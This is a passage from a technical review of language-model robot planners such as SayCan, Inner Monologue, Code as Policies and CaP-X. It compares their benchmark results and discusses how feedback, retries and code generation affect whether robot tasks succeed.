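| Long tasks | 15 | 47% | 33% | 20% | 0% |

In the tests of different starting states, the robot might be told to put a can on the far counter when it was already standing there with the can in its gripper. The right plan depends on facts that aren't in the instruction. Even without affordances, PaLM improved greatly on long tasks, reaching 60% with matched free text, but it scored only 36% on the different starting states, its lowest result. There were only 11 of these instructions, so the exact figure means little. Still, missing information would produce this pattern, since a better language model helps with difficult language but helps much less when the planner lacks facts it needs.

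Most failures on long tasks came from stopping too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. SayCan also handled negation poorly, as when a user asked for something other than an apple. Overall, Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances.

The researchers also removed the language model and gave each instruction directly to the imitation policies, which failed on all 101 instructions. When a program replaced each instruction with the most similar one the policies had learned, it chose correctly for 60% of the single-skill requests and for none of the others. The policies could perform short skills but could not work out which ones a request called for.

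### Usefulness that depends on the scene

SayCan's language score depends on the instruction and earlier steps but not the scene, while its affordances depend on the scene but not the instruction. Researchers can therefore replace either part without retraining the other, as they did when they moved from FLAN to PaLM. This separation causes problems when the scene determines what would be useful. If someone holding an apple is asked for one, finding another is feasible but no longer useful. Ahn and colleagues handled some of these cases by adding a rule against repeating a completed skill.

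Failures expose the same weakness. If the robot fails to grasp the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a step taken. Driving to the person scores close to 1, and putting the sponge down scores exactly 1, so the robot could go through the rest of the plan with an empty gripper. SayCan looks at the scene before each step, but its language model never learns what happened. (Inner Monologue, a follow-up from the same group, added this feedback in words.)

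Vague requests are difficult for a related reason. To carry out "bring me the fruit", the planner has to choose a particular fruit before it has any description of what is there. *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) repeated SayCan's kitchen tests and found that SayCan planned correctly for 85% of instructions that named the object and 33% of those that did not. In a modified version, the language model first wrote a short note about the scene, with an object detector influencing which objects it named. SayCan's ordinary scoring then chose the skills with that note in the prompt. Correct plans for the vague instructions rose to 58%, and successful executions rose from 25% to 44%. Results for instructions that already named the object stayed the same.

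### Planning without a fixed list

A fixed list of skills guarantees admissible commands but limits what the robot can do. SayCan's list has no skill for wiping a surface, so the best response to a spill is to bring a person a sponge. Adding a skill requires a label, a policy, an affordance and usually an example in the prompt. When Ahn and colleagues added drawers in August, all the plans were correct but only 33% of the executions succeeded, often because the robot had not opened the drawer wide enough. The affordance was a hand-written rule that treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. The robot did need to be there, but the rule greatly overestimated its chance of success.

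Lists also grow quickly when commands combine several objects. If a robot can put any of 20 objects on any of the others, it needs 380 labels for that one action, and SayCan has to score each one at every step.

In Grounded Decoding, the language model writes the command itself and a second model influences each piece of text, or token, as it goes. The program picks the next token w_n by maximizing

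p_LLM(w_n | earlier tokens, instruction) · p_G(all tokens so far | *s*)

where p_G, the grounding function, estimates how well the unfinished command fits the state *s*. After "pick up", it should give a high score if the robot can pick up anything at all. Once the name of an object follows, the score should stay high only for objects within reach.

The formula has the same form as SayCan's, and Huang and colleagues state the assumptions behind it. One is that, once the plan is known, the instruction and the scene provide no further information about each other. Another is that every plan is equally likely before the instruction is given. Without this second assumption, the derivation would divide the language model's probability by how common the phrase is overall. Omitting the division favors phrases just because they are common.

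On the Grounded Decoding paper's own tasks, SayCan succeeded 64% of the time and the simplest form of Grounded Decoding 50%, but SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens. A version of Grounded Decoding that kept several candidate commands open at once succeeded 60% of the time with about 4 times as many tokens as the simplest form. This version therefore used far fewer tokens than SayCan, though SayCan's fixed list remained slightly more reliable.

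The method can also combine affordances with other requirements. In a simulated task of packing boxes, one rule gave almost no weight to commands that mentioned knives or red boxes, which stood for hazards, and another favored two randomly chosen objects that the user supposedly preferred. Success rose from 11% to 79%. The comparison favors the new method, since a planner without these rules had no information about which objects the user preferred.

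Huang and colleagues argue that describing the scene in the prompt is often not enough, because an object may be visible but out of reach, or a block may have another block on top of it. Both facts are easy to put into words, however, once something has measured them. It is harder to estimate reliably what a particular robot can do, and for this Grounded Decoding depends on its grounding functions, just as SayCan depends on its value functions. The researchers used a different grounding function in each environment and left open whether a general one was possible.

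### Looking more than one step ahead

SayCan judges each skill only from the present state, so it can choose one that is easy now but makes a later one impossible. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put a blue box on a rack when the box is out of reach. The robot can pick up a hook, pull the box closer, pick up the box and place it, but where it grips the hook determines whether it can pull the box far enough.

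As an invented example, suppose one grip succeeds with probability 0.95 but then gives only a 0.2 chance of pulling the box into reach, while another succeeds with probability 0.85 and then gives a 0.8 chance. A planner that looks one step ahead chooses the first grip, even though its chance of success over both steps is 0.19, compared with 0.68 for the second.

Text2Motion makes this calculation for the whole plan before the robot moves. A language model proposes skills, and learned models predict the state that each one would leave behind. A search then looks for the grips, positions and distances *a*₁ to *a*_H that maximize the product of the skills' values:

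P(plan succeeds) ≈ Q₁(*s*₁, *a*₁) · Q₂(*s*₂, *a*₂) · … · Q_H(*s*_H, *a*_H)

Here Q is a value function that depends on both the state and the chosen movement. The language model also translates the instruction into a goal, such as two boxes on the rack, and a program checks whether the predicted states reach it. SayCan instead relies on the model to choose "done" at the right time.

Lin and colleagues compared the planners on six tabletop tasks, with ten random arrangements of each. Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners, including a version of SayCan that scored only the skills the language model had proposed. Two of the tasks had instructions that spelled out the steps, which left the language model little to work out. On these tasks, the one-step planners completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but succeeded in no more than 20% of attempts.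 Telling the language model the state after every step made almost no difference, because neither the language model nor the one-step affordances performed the geometric calculation that the tasks required.

Lin and colleagues chose these tasks because early movements constrain later ones, so the 13% does not measure how SayCan does in general. Many of SayCan's kitchen tasks consisted of fetching and delivering one object. Text2Motion also needed to know the exact positions of the relevant objects, which a robot in an ordinary room has to estimate.

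In three of the tasks in the same experiments, the text listed the objects on the table but not whether the robot could reach them, so no planner could tell from the text whether it needed the hook. When the language model wrote complete plans before any check of their geometry, it failed to produce a workable plan 80% of the time. When the value functions guided the choice of each skill, the planner found a workable plan more than 90% of the time.

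Lin and colleagues also found that a value function's estimate can be much too high in a situation unlike any in its training, such as placing a dish when the robot isn't holding one. They trained several value functions for each skill and rejected any step on which the estimates disagreed too much. SayCan had no such check, so its coverage problem could appear in the affordances as well as in the language model.

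### Sensible plans that still hit the cupboard

More recent work uses values to choose among different ways of performing a skill. Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a system called LLM-TALE in *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan how a robot arm should put an open box into a cupboard. GPT-4o listed two ways to grasp the box, from the top or the side, and two ways to place it, upright or lying flat. Laying the box flat would spill its contents, and grasping it from the top made it hard to place without spilling, though all four combinations sound reasonable.

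LLM-TALE keeps all the options and lets a robot in a simulator try them. It chooses options with higher values more often, but still sometimes chooses ones it has rarely tried. After about 50,000 steps of training, it had settled on grasping the box from the side and placing it upright. The robot also learned to make small corrections to its default movements, which were straight lines toward the positions GPT-4o had suggested.

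Luijkx and colleagues then ran both versions on a real arm, 15 times each. The trained policy succeeded 14 times. The uncorrected plan failed every time because the arm collided with the cupboard.

The researchers called the plans "semantically plausible yet physically infeasible", which also describes GPT-3's suggestion of a vacuum cleaner. But the result is weak evidence of what GPT-4o could not work out. The researchers did not tell it that the box had to stay upright, and they applied that rule only as a reward during training. GPT-4o also did not choose the arm's path. A simple controller drew a straight line to the target, and many of those lines went through the cupboard. Missing information and a crude interface could account for all 15 failures. A fairer test would give the model the rule, the shape of the cupboard and control over the path. Later experiments, in which models issue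 movements themselves, come closer to this.

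## Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

SayCan's language model receives no feedback when a skill fails, so it can keep planning as if the skill had worked. Inner Monologue, which the same group released in July 2022, adds the outcome of each step to the prompt before the model chooses the next one.

Huang and colleagues did not train the language models further. Instead, they put examples of feedback and how to respond to it in the prompt. The models accepted only text, so other software or a person first had to put each observation into words.

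### What goes into the prompt

| Feedback | Example of the added text | Source in the kitchen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the last skill | "success: no" | A trained detector |
| Description of the scene | "scene: coke can, apple" | A person |
| Answer to the planner's question | "There are kettle chips and apple on the table" | A person |

The success detector compared camera images from before and after a skill and estimated whether the skill had worked. To reduce false reports of success, a second model used the same images to pick the skill the robot had most likely performed. The system counted a success only if that skill matched the one the planner had chosen.

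A scene description can reveal problems that a success report misses. In one example on a simulated table, the robot moves three blocks to a corner one at a time. The last block arrives, but the first is no longer in place. A success report would cover only the last move. The scene description lists the goals achieved so far, and the first block is missing from the list, so the planner has the robot move it again.

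Questions let the planner request a fact that nobody thought to provide. In Inner Monologue, a person answered them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat with the Environment*, had the robot find the answers itself. Their simulated robot had to pick up a block of a certain material, such as glass, which it could not identify by sight. The language model could tell it to knock on a block, touch it or weigh it, and then received a description such as "It sounds tinkling". (Later systems in which the model writes programs return execution traces and images in a similar way.)

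### A grasp that fails

In one demonstration, Huang and colleagues asked a robot to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. The planner first chose a purple block, which the researchers had made too heavy to lift, and the grasp failed. After receiving a hint that the block was too heavy, the planner gave "find a lighter block" as its next step, and the robot completed the task.

The prompt's examples included robots repeating a failed grasp, but nothing like this change of goal. However, the planner could change its approach only because the feedback included a hint about the cause of the failure. A report of failure alone would have been equally consistent with the gripper slipping, in which case trying the same block again would have been sensible.

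### Results on two tables and in a kitchen

The simulated tests used a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters and covered eight tasks, such as stacking blocks or putting them in bowls of matching colors. Each method had 50 attempts at each task, and the researchers added random errors to the robot's vision and movements. A planner that received only a list of objects succeeded 38% of the time on average. Reports of success or failure raised this to 43%, and descriptions of progress toward the goal raised it to 51%.

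The gains varied widely by task. Progress descriptions raised success at matching blocks to bowls from 56% to 82%, but success at putting all the blocks on one side or in one corner stayed at 30%. Stacking all the blocks improved from 4% to only 26%; feedback can prompt another attempt at stacking, but it doesn't make the arm more precise.

On a real table, the same language model controlled an arm with a suction gripper. The tasks were to finish a stack of three blocks and to sort fruit from bottles. The researchers again added errors to the arm's movements. The baseline planner used only a view of the scene from the start, when some objects were hidden behind or beneath others, and succeeded in 4 of 20 runs. Updated object lists raised this to 9, success reports raised it to 8, and both together raised it to 18. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains, probably because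 most runs involved both a hidden object and a failed movement.

The kitchen tests compared Inner Monologue with SayCan on eight instructions, using PaLM and the same kind of robot. In some runs, people interfered to make a skill fail.

| Kitchen tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Driving and handling | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
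| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Driving and handling, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All runs | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Huang and colleagues report 120 runs in total. The percentages are consistent with about 40 runs per method, with as few as four in some rows, so the overall improvement is more reliable than any single row. The rise from 0% to 75%, for example, may be a change from zero to three successes in four runs.

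The middle column is the better test of an automatic system, because a person supplied the object lists for the last column. When the researchers tried two existing object detectors on ten kitchen episodes, one missed 28% of the objects. The other missed fewer, but most of its detections were wrong.

The kitchen tests also lacked a baseline that repeated any skill the detector had marked as failed. A short program could do that without a language model, and such retries might account for much of the gain from success reports. Cases where the model had to choose a different skill, as with the heavy block, are stronger evidence that it used the feedback. Even so, Huang and colleagues saw planners sometimes ignore the feedback and propose skills involving objects that were not in the scene.

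### The same loop in text

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar loop to environments that already respond in words, including ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. With the best of six prompts for each method, PaLM solved 71% of 134 games when it wrote down its reasoning between actions and 45% when it only acted. Both versions received the result of every action, so the difference measures the benefit of written reasoning, not of feedback.

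The source of that benefit is disputed. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, repeated the ALFWorld tests with four other models and varied the prompt. When they moved all the reasoning in the examples to the beginning instead of spreading it between actions, three of the four models improved, including GPT-4, which rose from 23.3% to 43.3%. Performance dropped sharply when the examples showed a different type of task from the one the model had to do. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct depends mainly on examples that closely resemble the task. This weakens the case for written reasoning but not the case for feedback, because the models observed the game in every variation.

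### What a retry is worth

Suppose a plan has eight steps and each succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the robot can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The chance that the whole plan succeeds rises to 0.99⁸, or 92%.

This calculation assumes that the robot notices every failure, that every failure is reversible, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A more general formula for the success of one step is

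P(step) = p + (1 − p) · d · r · q

where p is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, d is the chance that the robot notices a failure, r is the chance that the failure can be reversed, and q is the chance that the second attempt succeeds. The table keeps p at 0.9. The other values are invented.

| Case | One step | All eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 0.900 | 43% |
| One retry, all assumptions hold (d = 1, r = 1, q = 0.9) | 0.990 | 92% |
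| The robot notices half of its failures (d = 0.5) | 0.945 | 64% |
| 70% of failures are reversible (r = 0.7) | 0.963 | 74% |
| A second attempt works 30% of the time (q = 0.3) | 0.930 | 56% |
| All three problems at once | 0.911 | 47% |

Some failures leave no sign, like the contaminated food in SIMMER. Others can't be undone. A robot can pick up a dropped sponge but can't restore a dropped egg, although a simulator with unlimited resets removes this problem. And if a block is too heavy to lift, the second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. With all three problems, the retry adds only 4 percentage points, and the values behind that figure are plausible for a household robot.

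### Noticing a failure

The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a step succeeds but the robot concludes it failed. *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found that these can ruin a system that checks its work. Its robot arm used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to check each action against its expected effects. Sorting three objects required six checks. If a single wrong answer spoils the run, a checker that is right 90% of the time allows 0.9⁶, or 53%, of runs to succeed.

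In separate tests of this checking task, Gemini 3 Flash was right 100% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 58.2% of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 would succeed in only about 4% of runs. It almost never succeeded when it controlled the real arm, which Guo and colleagues attributed mainly to faulty checks, such as reporting that the gripper was empty after a successful grasp.

When the checks work, they make a clear difference. In another test, a person took a fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. Two versions of the system without checks continued as if the robot still held the fruit. The full version detected the loss, made a new plan and finished the task. All three used the same model, cameras and skills.

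Models may be poor at noticing failures partly because they see few of them in training. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, point out that most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. They altered recordings of successes to build a set of more than 36,000 examples, half of them failures, and used it to train several models to recognize failed steps. On three tests with real images, the accuracy of one existing model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, rose from 78% to 82%, from 59% to 65% and from 76% to 77%. The researchers' own model reached 86%, 77% and 85%. These gains support the idea that a lack of failure examples explains part of the problem, though even the best model was still wrong about one time in six.

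### Repeating the same mistake

A robot may know that a step failed without knowing why. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (Da Mota Bruno, Sim and Hagiwara, 2026) tests a planner for household service robots on 100 spoken-style commands, such as fetching a drink or guiding a person. The planner produces one action at a time and receives feedback after each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it planned 88% of the commands correctly, although the researchers supplied the correct category for each one.

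They also ran ten tasks on a real Toyota robot in a laboratory laid out as a home. All ten plans were correct, but the robot completed only six tasks. In one failure, the vision software could not find a bottle of green tea under the room's lighting. In another, the robot did not identify a person by shirt color within 30 seconds, even though the person was in view throughout. In a third, the robot misjudged its position and stopped in the wrong place.

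Da Mota Bruno and colleagues write that the planner "cannot inspect perception or localization failures" and may therefore repeat them. If the planner learns only that the robot found no bottle, it can't tell a missing bottle from one in bad light. Looking again from the same spot won't help in either case, and approaching from another side would help only if the bottle is there. The ten trials don't show how often this repetition happens, and the researchers left replanning from the robot's logs to future work. But *VLA-FAIL*, a 2026 study of failure detection, describes other robot policies that retry an action in an infinite loop.

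*Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that gave the planner many chances to recover. It used 46 simulated homes and five kinds of task, such as gathering items for breakfast. Each home had two obstacles, such as a closed container or an object in the way. The robot knew the rooms and furniture but not where the smaller objects were. The researchers ran each method once per home.

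| Method | Homes completed, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Language-model planner, up to 20 retries | 8 (17.4%) |
| The same planner after exploring the home | 19 (41.3%) |
| Rule-based planner after exploring the home | 46 (100%) |
| Combined system (EPoG) | 42 (91.3%) |

If each retry had an independent 20% chance of getting past an obstacle, at least one of 20 would succeed 99% of the time. The retries were shared across the whole task, so a run with many separate errors could have used them up. Still, 38 failures out of 46 suggest that the planner often repeated an approach that could not work. Yang and colleagues report that it went to the wrong places to pick up or put down objects, and sometimes never found everything it needed.

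The rule-based planner had a perfect score, but it had handwritten procedures for exceptions. EPoG used the language model for the narrower jobs of guessing where missing objects might be and suggesting how to get past an obstacle, while a conventional algorithm worked out the order of the steps. EPoG did not explore the whole home first. Its failures occurred when the language model had to deal with several obstacles at once.

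Exploration more than doubled the language-model planner's success without any retraining. Like the gains in Inner Monologue, this shows that the failures it fixed came from missing information rather than an inability to use it. The language model still failed in 27 homes. The rule-based planner succeeded in all of them after the same exploration, so the information was sufficient for a planner that could use it. The format of the scene description or gaps in the language model's training could explain these failures, and more retries would not show which.

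## Code as Policies and CaP-X: plans written as programs

The planner that succeeded in all 46 of Yang and colleagues' simulated homes relied on procedures that people had written. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the procedures instead. The model, Codex, had no training on robots. Given an instruction in ordinary language, it writes a short Python program that calls some functions that return what the robot perceives, such as the position of a named object, and others that move the robot. The robot's computer works out conditions, loops and geometry while the program runs.

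### A program compared with a list of sentences

Suppose the instruction is to move any cup that stands too close to the edge of a table. A planner that writes sentences might produce this:

1. Find a cup near the edge of the table.
2. Pick up the cup.
3. Put the cup in the middle of the table.
4. Repeat for any other cups.

A program for the same task (an invented example) could look like this:

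```python
# Move any cup within 10 cm of the edge to the middle of the table.
for cup in find_all("cup"):
    tries = 0
    while distance_to_edge(cup) < 0.10 and tries < 3:
        spot = free_spot_near(table_center())
        pick_and_place(cup, spot)
        tries = tries + 1
```

The list doesn't define "near", and its last step isn't a command that a robot like SayCan's would accept. The program sets the distance at 10 centimeters and handles however many cups the camera finds. If a grasp slips and the cup stays where it was, the next measurement shows this and the robot tries again, up to three times. The robot looks for a free spot before every move to avoid putting one cup on top of another.

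Programs can also adjust a movement without a new skill. To move a Coke can "a bit to the right", SayCan would need a skill with that label. In an example by Liang and colleagues, the program reads the gripper's position, adds 10 centimeters and moves the gripper there.

A program still checks only what its writer anticipated. The program above is closed loop only for the cup's distance from the edge. It has no instructions for what to do if a cup rolls onto the floor, and the model that wrote it plays no further part once it is running.

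The prompt contains the names of the available functions and examples of instructions with matching code. If the model's program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system asks the model to write that function too, and repeats this for any function still missing. On 37 robot-themed programming problems, this method raised the best model's score from 81% to 95%.

### Results in 2022

The main experiment consisted of 50 trials per task with a simulated arm and colored blocks and bowls. Eight tasks had several steps, such as putting blocks in matching bowls. Six others required geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. Liang and colleagues compared their method with a planner that wrote sentences and with CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations.

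| Tasks | CLIPort | Planner writing sentences | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar instructions and details | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Several steps, new instructions and details | 0.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Geometry, familiar instructions and details | 97.3% | not applicable | 89.3% |
| Geometry, new instructions and details | 0.0% | not applicable | 62.0% |

"Details" here means things like which object to move and which corner to put it in. CLIPort did best on the geometric tasks it had practiced and failed on almost everything new, which is consistent with a gap in training coverage. Codex did much better with new instructions but still dropped 17 and 27 percentage points. The researchers also ran programs on real robots, including one in a kitchen, but reported no success rates for those runs.

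Code as Policies acknowledges that its method struggled with requests much more complex than the examples it was given, such as building a house out of blocks. The method also assumed that every instruction was possible, and nobody could tell whether a program would work before running it.

### Checking preconditions

In the same month, *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) used programs to deal with the missing steps that had made so many VirtualHome plans fail. Its prompt listed the agent's commands and the objects in the home, and its example programs checked preconditions before acting. Before putting salmon in a microwave, for instance, the program checks that the agent is holding the salmon and is close to the microwave, and that the door is open. If the door is closed, the program opens it.

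On ten household tasks, GPT-3 met every goal in 34% of runs with these checks and 28% without them. Without the explanatory comments in the example programs, the rates were 30% with the checks and 18% without them. Results varied by several points between runs, so the exact benefit is uncertain. Huang and colleagues' phrase-matching method never succeeded on these tasks, but it had no list of the objects in the home.

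The checks depended on knowing the state of the environment. In VirtualHome, the simulator supplied the relevant facts, and a language model used them to judge whether each condition held. Singh and colleagues left the checks out on a real robot arm because the state was too uncertain.

### How much the ready-made functions contribute

In the cup program, most of the difficulty is hidden inside `free_spot_near` and `pick_and_place`. Someone had to write those functions, or train a network to do the same thing, before the model could call them. A high success rate may therefore reflect the quality of the functions as much as the ability of the model.

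Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the earlier work in *CaP-X*. Their example, a function that stacks objects in order, is slightly unfair because Codex wrote that function itself in the 2022 paper. The objection still holds, though, because Codex built it from a ready-made function that put one object on another.

CaP-X tested 12 models on the same seven simulated tasks with different amounts of help. The tasks were: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. Each model had 100 trials per task in each condition. In the conditions with several turns, the model could write another program after seeing the results of the last one, but the scene was not reset in between.

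| Turns | Functions | Object positions | Help for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | High-level | Exact | None |
| One | High-level | Sensed | None |
| One | Basic | Sensed | Examples of each function in use |
| One | Basic | Sensed | None |
| Several | High-level | Sensed | Printed output and error messages |
| Several | High-level | Sensed | Output, messages and camera images |
| Several | High-level | Sensed | Output, messages and text descriptions of what changed |
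| Several | Basic | Sensed | Output, messages, text descriptions and examples |

With the high-level functions, a program can lift a cube in a few lines by requesting a grasp for "red cube", moving there and closing the gripper. With the basic functions, the program has to find the cube's pixels in the camera image, use depth measurements to locate them in space, choose among possible grasps, convert the chosen grasp from the camera's coordinates to the room's, and calculate the angles of the arm's joints. Even the basic functions include trained networks that outline objects and propose grasps, so a program using them is still far from controlling the motors directly.

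In the single-turn tests, average success fell at each step from high-level functions with exact positions to basic functions without examples. Crashes explain only part of the drop; other programs ran to the end without completing the task. Switching from high-level to basic functions may lower success more than this comparison shows, because the better of the two basic conditions included examples and the high-level conditions did not.

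### What human programmers achieved

Seven of the researchers wrote programs for the same tasks with the same functions, and their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. None of the models matched this rate on their first attempt when using the basic functions.

The human programs show that the functions and sensors were good enough for the tasks, but the models did not produce a program that worked. The comparison favored the researchers, though. All seven had at least two years' experience programming robots, and they could run and fix their code as often as they liked, while the models had to submit their first draft. The simple tasks took the researchers less than a day, and peg insertion and the handover took two to three weeks each.

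### Error messages, images and descriptions

Letting the models see printed output and error messages and then write another program improved most of their results. They often added print statements to see what the perception functions had measured. In one restacking run, the printed output showed that the red cube was about 70 centimeters from the robot's base, but the planned grasp was only about 10 centimeters from the base. The model concluded that the grasp was wrong, and its next program rejected any grasp that close to the base.

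Restacking also exposed a different weakness. With a simple prompt and no image, the models did not write code to check how the cubes were arranged before moving them, although they had functions for doing so.

Surprisingly, success fell when the researchers added the current camera image to the output and error messages. When a separate vision-language model described the scene in words, and after each turn described what had changed, success was higher than with the image or with the output and error messages alone.

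Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble using code and images of physical execution together because they rarely train on the two together, but they did not test this. The difference could also come from the interface. The describing model received both the previous and current images and reported whether the task was complete. The programming model given raw images received only the current one and had to judge completion itself.

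Researchers could help separate the two explanations by giving the programming model both images and having it describe the changes before writing any code. If that removed the gap, the interface would be the more likely cause. If the gap closed only after training on code paired with images, that would support the coverage hypothesis.

### Replacing the human-made functions

Feedback recovered much of the performance the models lost when using basic functions. Gemini 3 Pro did better with basic functions, examples, several turns and text descriptions than with high-level functions and a single turn. The researchers then built CaP-Agent0, which adds a library of nine helper functions, such as one that converts pixels to positions in the room. Gemini had assembled the library from successful programs by all 12 models. CaP-Agent0 also generates nine candidate programs per turn, three each from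 Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a further model combines them into one.

| Task | CaP-Agent0's success in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
| Stack cubes | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Restack cubes | 89% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 74% |
| Hand over an object | 20% |
| Insert a peg | 0% |

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. Its library may have helped, since it came from successful programs for these same tasks, although the functions in it do general geometry rather than solve the tasks themselves.

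The two worst results are on the tasks that took people weeks. Fu and colleagues say that programs remain brittle where the robot has to keep adjusting while it touches something, as in insertion or pouring. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from visual input, gives the more general reason that code consists of discrete symbols, while physical movement is continuous and partly random. Such programs are therefore hard to write, but not impossible. The human programs averaged 88.5% over seven tasks, and that average could not have exceeded 85.7% if they had also scored zero on peg insertion.

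On 30 tasks from another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, CaP-Agent0's average success rate was only 12% to 26%, depending on the type of task and what the researchers had changed. Some failures came from its tools. The network that outlines objects confused a can of alphabet soup with a can of tomato sauce, and the motion software ignored obstacles, so the arm knocked things over as it reached for the target. π0.5, a model trained on recordings of robots, did about as well overall when the objects had swapped places. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 succeeded no more than 1% of the time on average, compared with 14% to 18% for CaP-Agent0.

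### Training on the results of running code

The strongest evidence for the coverage explanation in *CaP-X* comes from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Before any extra training, the model wrote a program for putting a red cube on a green one that moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without first picking up the red cube. GPT-3's popcorn plan had the same kind of gap four years earlier.

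The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, running its programs in the simulator and rewarding those that worked. The programs used exact object positions during training and positions from sensors during testing.

| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
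| Wipe up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The stacking program that the model wrote after training picked up the red cube first and calculated the height from the cubes' measured sizes, whereas the earlier program had used a fixed 5 centimeters. The model had evidently lacked experience of what happens when a program runs, and a modest amount of it removed many of the failures.

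The result covers only three tasks. The model practiced each one before the test and had the high-level functions throughout. It also succeeded on close variants, such as putting a tennis ball on a cube, but the researchers don't report whether practice on these tasks helps with unrelated ones. A large gain on unrelated tasks would be much better evidence that the model had learned to respect preconditions in general.

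### Leaving the seeing to the model

In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the conditions in *CaP-X* often differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each kind of help contributes. Their benchmark, released in September 2026, keeps the interface fixed and removes more of the help. The model gets camera images but no depth sensor, no network that finds objects and no grasp planner. To locate an object, it must pick out the same point in different images, and the software then calculates the position from those points. The model also decides where to grasp, but shared software still plans the arm's path and moves the joints.

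The benchmark has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including handovers, stacking and tool use. Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, giving each three attempts per task. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded.

| Model and harness | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 73.3% | 22 |
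| Claude Opus 5, the benchmark's own harness | 49.3% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 45.3% | 14 |

The next best model in the benchmark's own harness, Gemini 3.6 Flash, succeeded 20.0% of the time. Changing the harness had little effect on Opus's success rate but a larger effect on how many tasks it could solve. Astra ran in Codex CLI, so its lead doesn't measure the model alone.

The models in this benchmark wrote code while looking at raw camera images, and the best succeeded nearly three-quarters of the time. Whatever made images harmful in *CaP-X* therefore didn't prevent a newer model from performing well. But the benchmark didn't test models without images or with text descriptions instead, so it can't show whether the newer models have overcome the problem or are just better at everything else.

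Many failures came after the robot had carried out the program's commands exactly. The arm reached the commanded position, but the object was misaligned or had slipped from the gripper. Models also misjudged whether they had finished. The benchmark gives them no success signal, so they have to decide when to stop from the images and the robot's sensors. Each task always starts from the same arrangement of objects, so the scores don't measure how well a model would cope with a different one.

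### Reusable tools

When a program runs from start to finish, the model cannot revise its plan partway through. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead divided the work between two agents. A programming agent, mainly Claude Fable 5.1, wrote tools for actions such as picking up and placing an object, pouring, and pressing a button. The researchers fixed a set of 13 tools before the tests. A second agent then called one tool at a time, looked at the result and decided what to do next.

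They tested four models as the second agent on five simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, with five attempts at each task. The models succeeded 53% of the time with the tools and 18% when they chose each position of the gripper themselves. (A later section covers that kind of direct control.)

Much of the gain came from two tasks with unusually specific tools. The tools for swapping blocks included a procedure for putting a block on a pad, and success on that task rose from 0% to between 80% and 100%. For pouring balls into a vase, the researchers had a new tool written after a first round of tests, then repeated the attempts with it. The next table omits these tasks in turn.

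| Tasks counted | Direct control | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 18% | 53% |
| Without swapping blocks | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Without swapping blocks or pouring balls | 30% | 38.3% |

On the last three tasks, the totals are 18 and 23 successes in 60 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. The objection to Code as Policies therefore applies here too, even though an AI agent wrote these functions.

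A second comparison avoids this problem because the models had the same tools in both conditions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 24% of the time when each wrote a complete program in advance, which then ran without them, and 56% of the time when they chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one. Excluding the block-swapping task, the success rates were 27.5% and 47.5%. The samples are small, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that a planner does better when it can respond to what happened. A person using the same tools succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so the tools were rarely the cause of the models' failures.

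### Project Fetch

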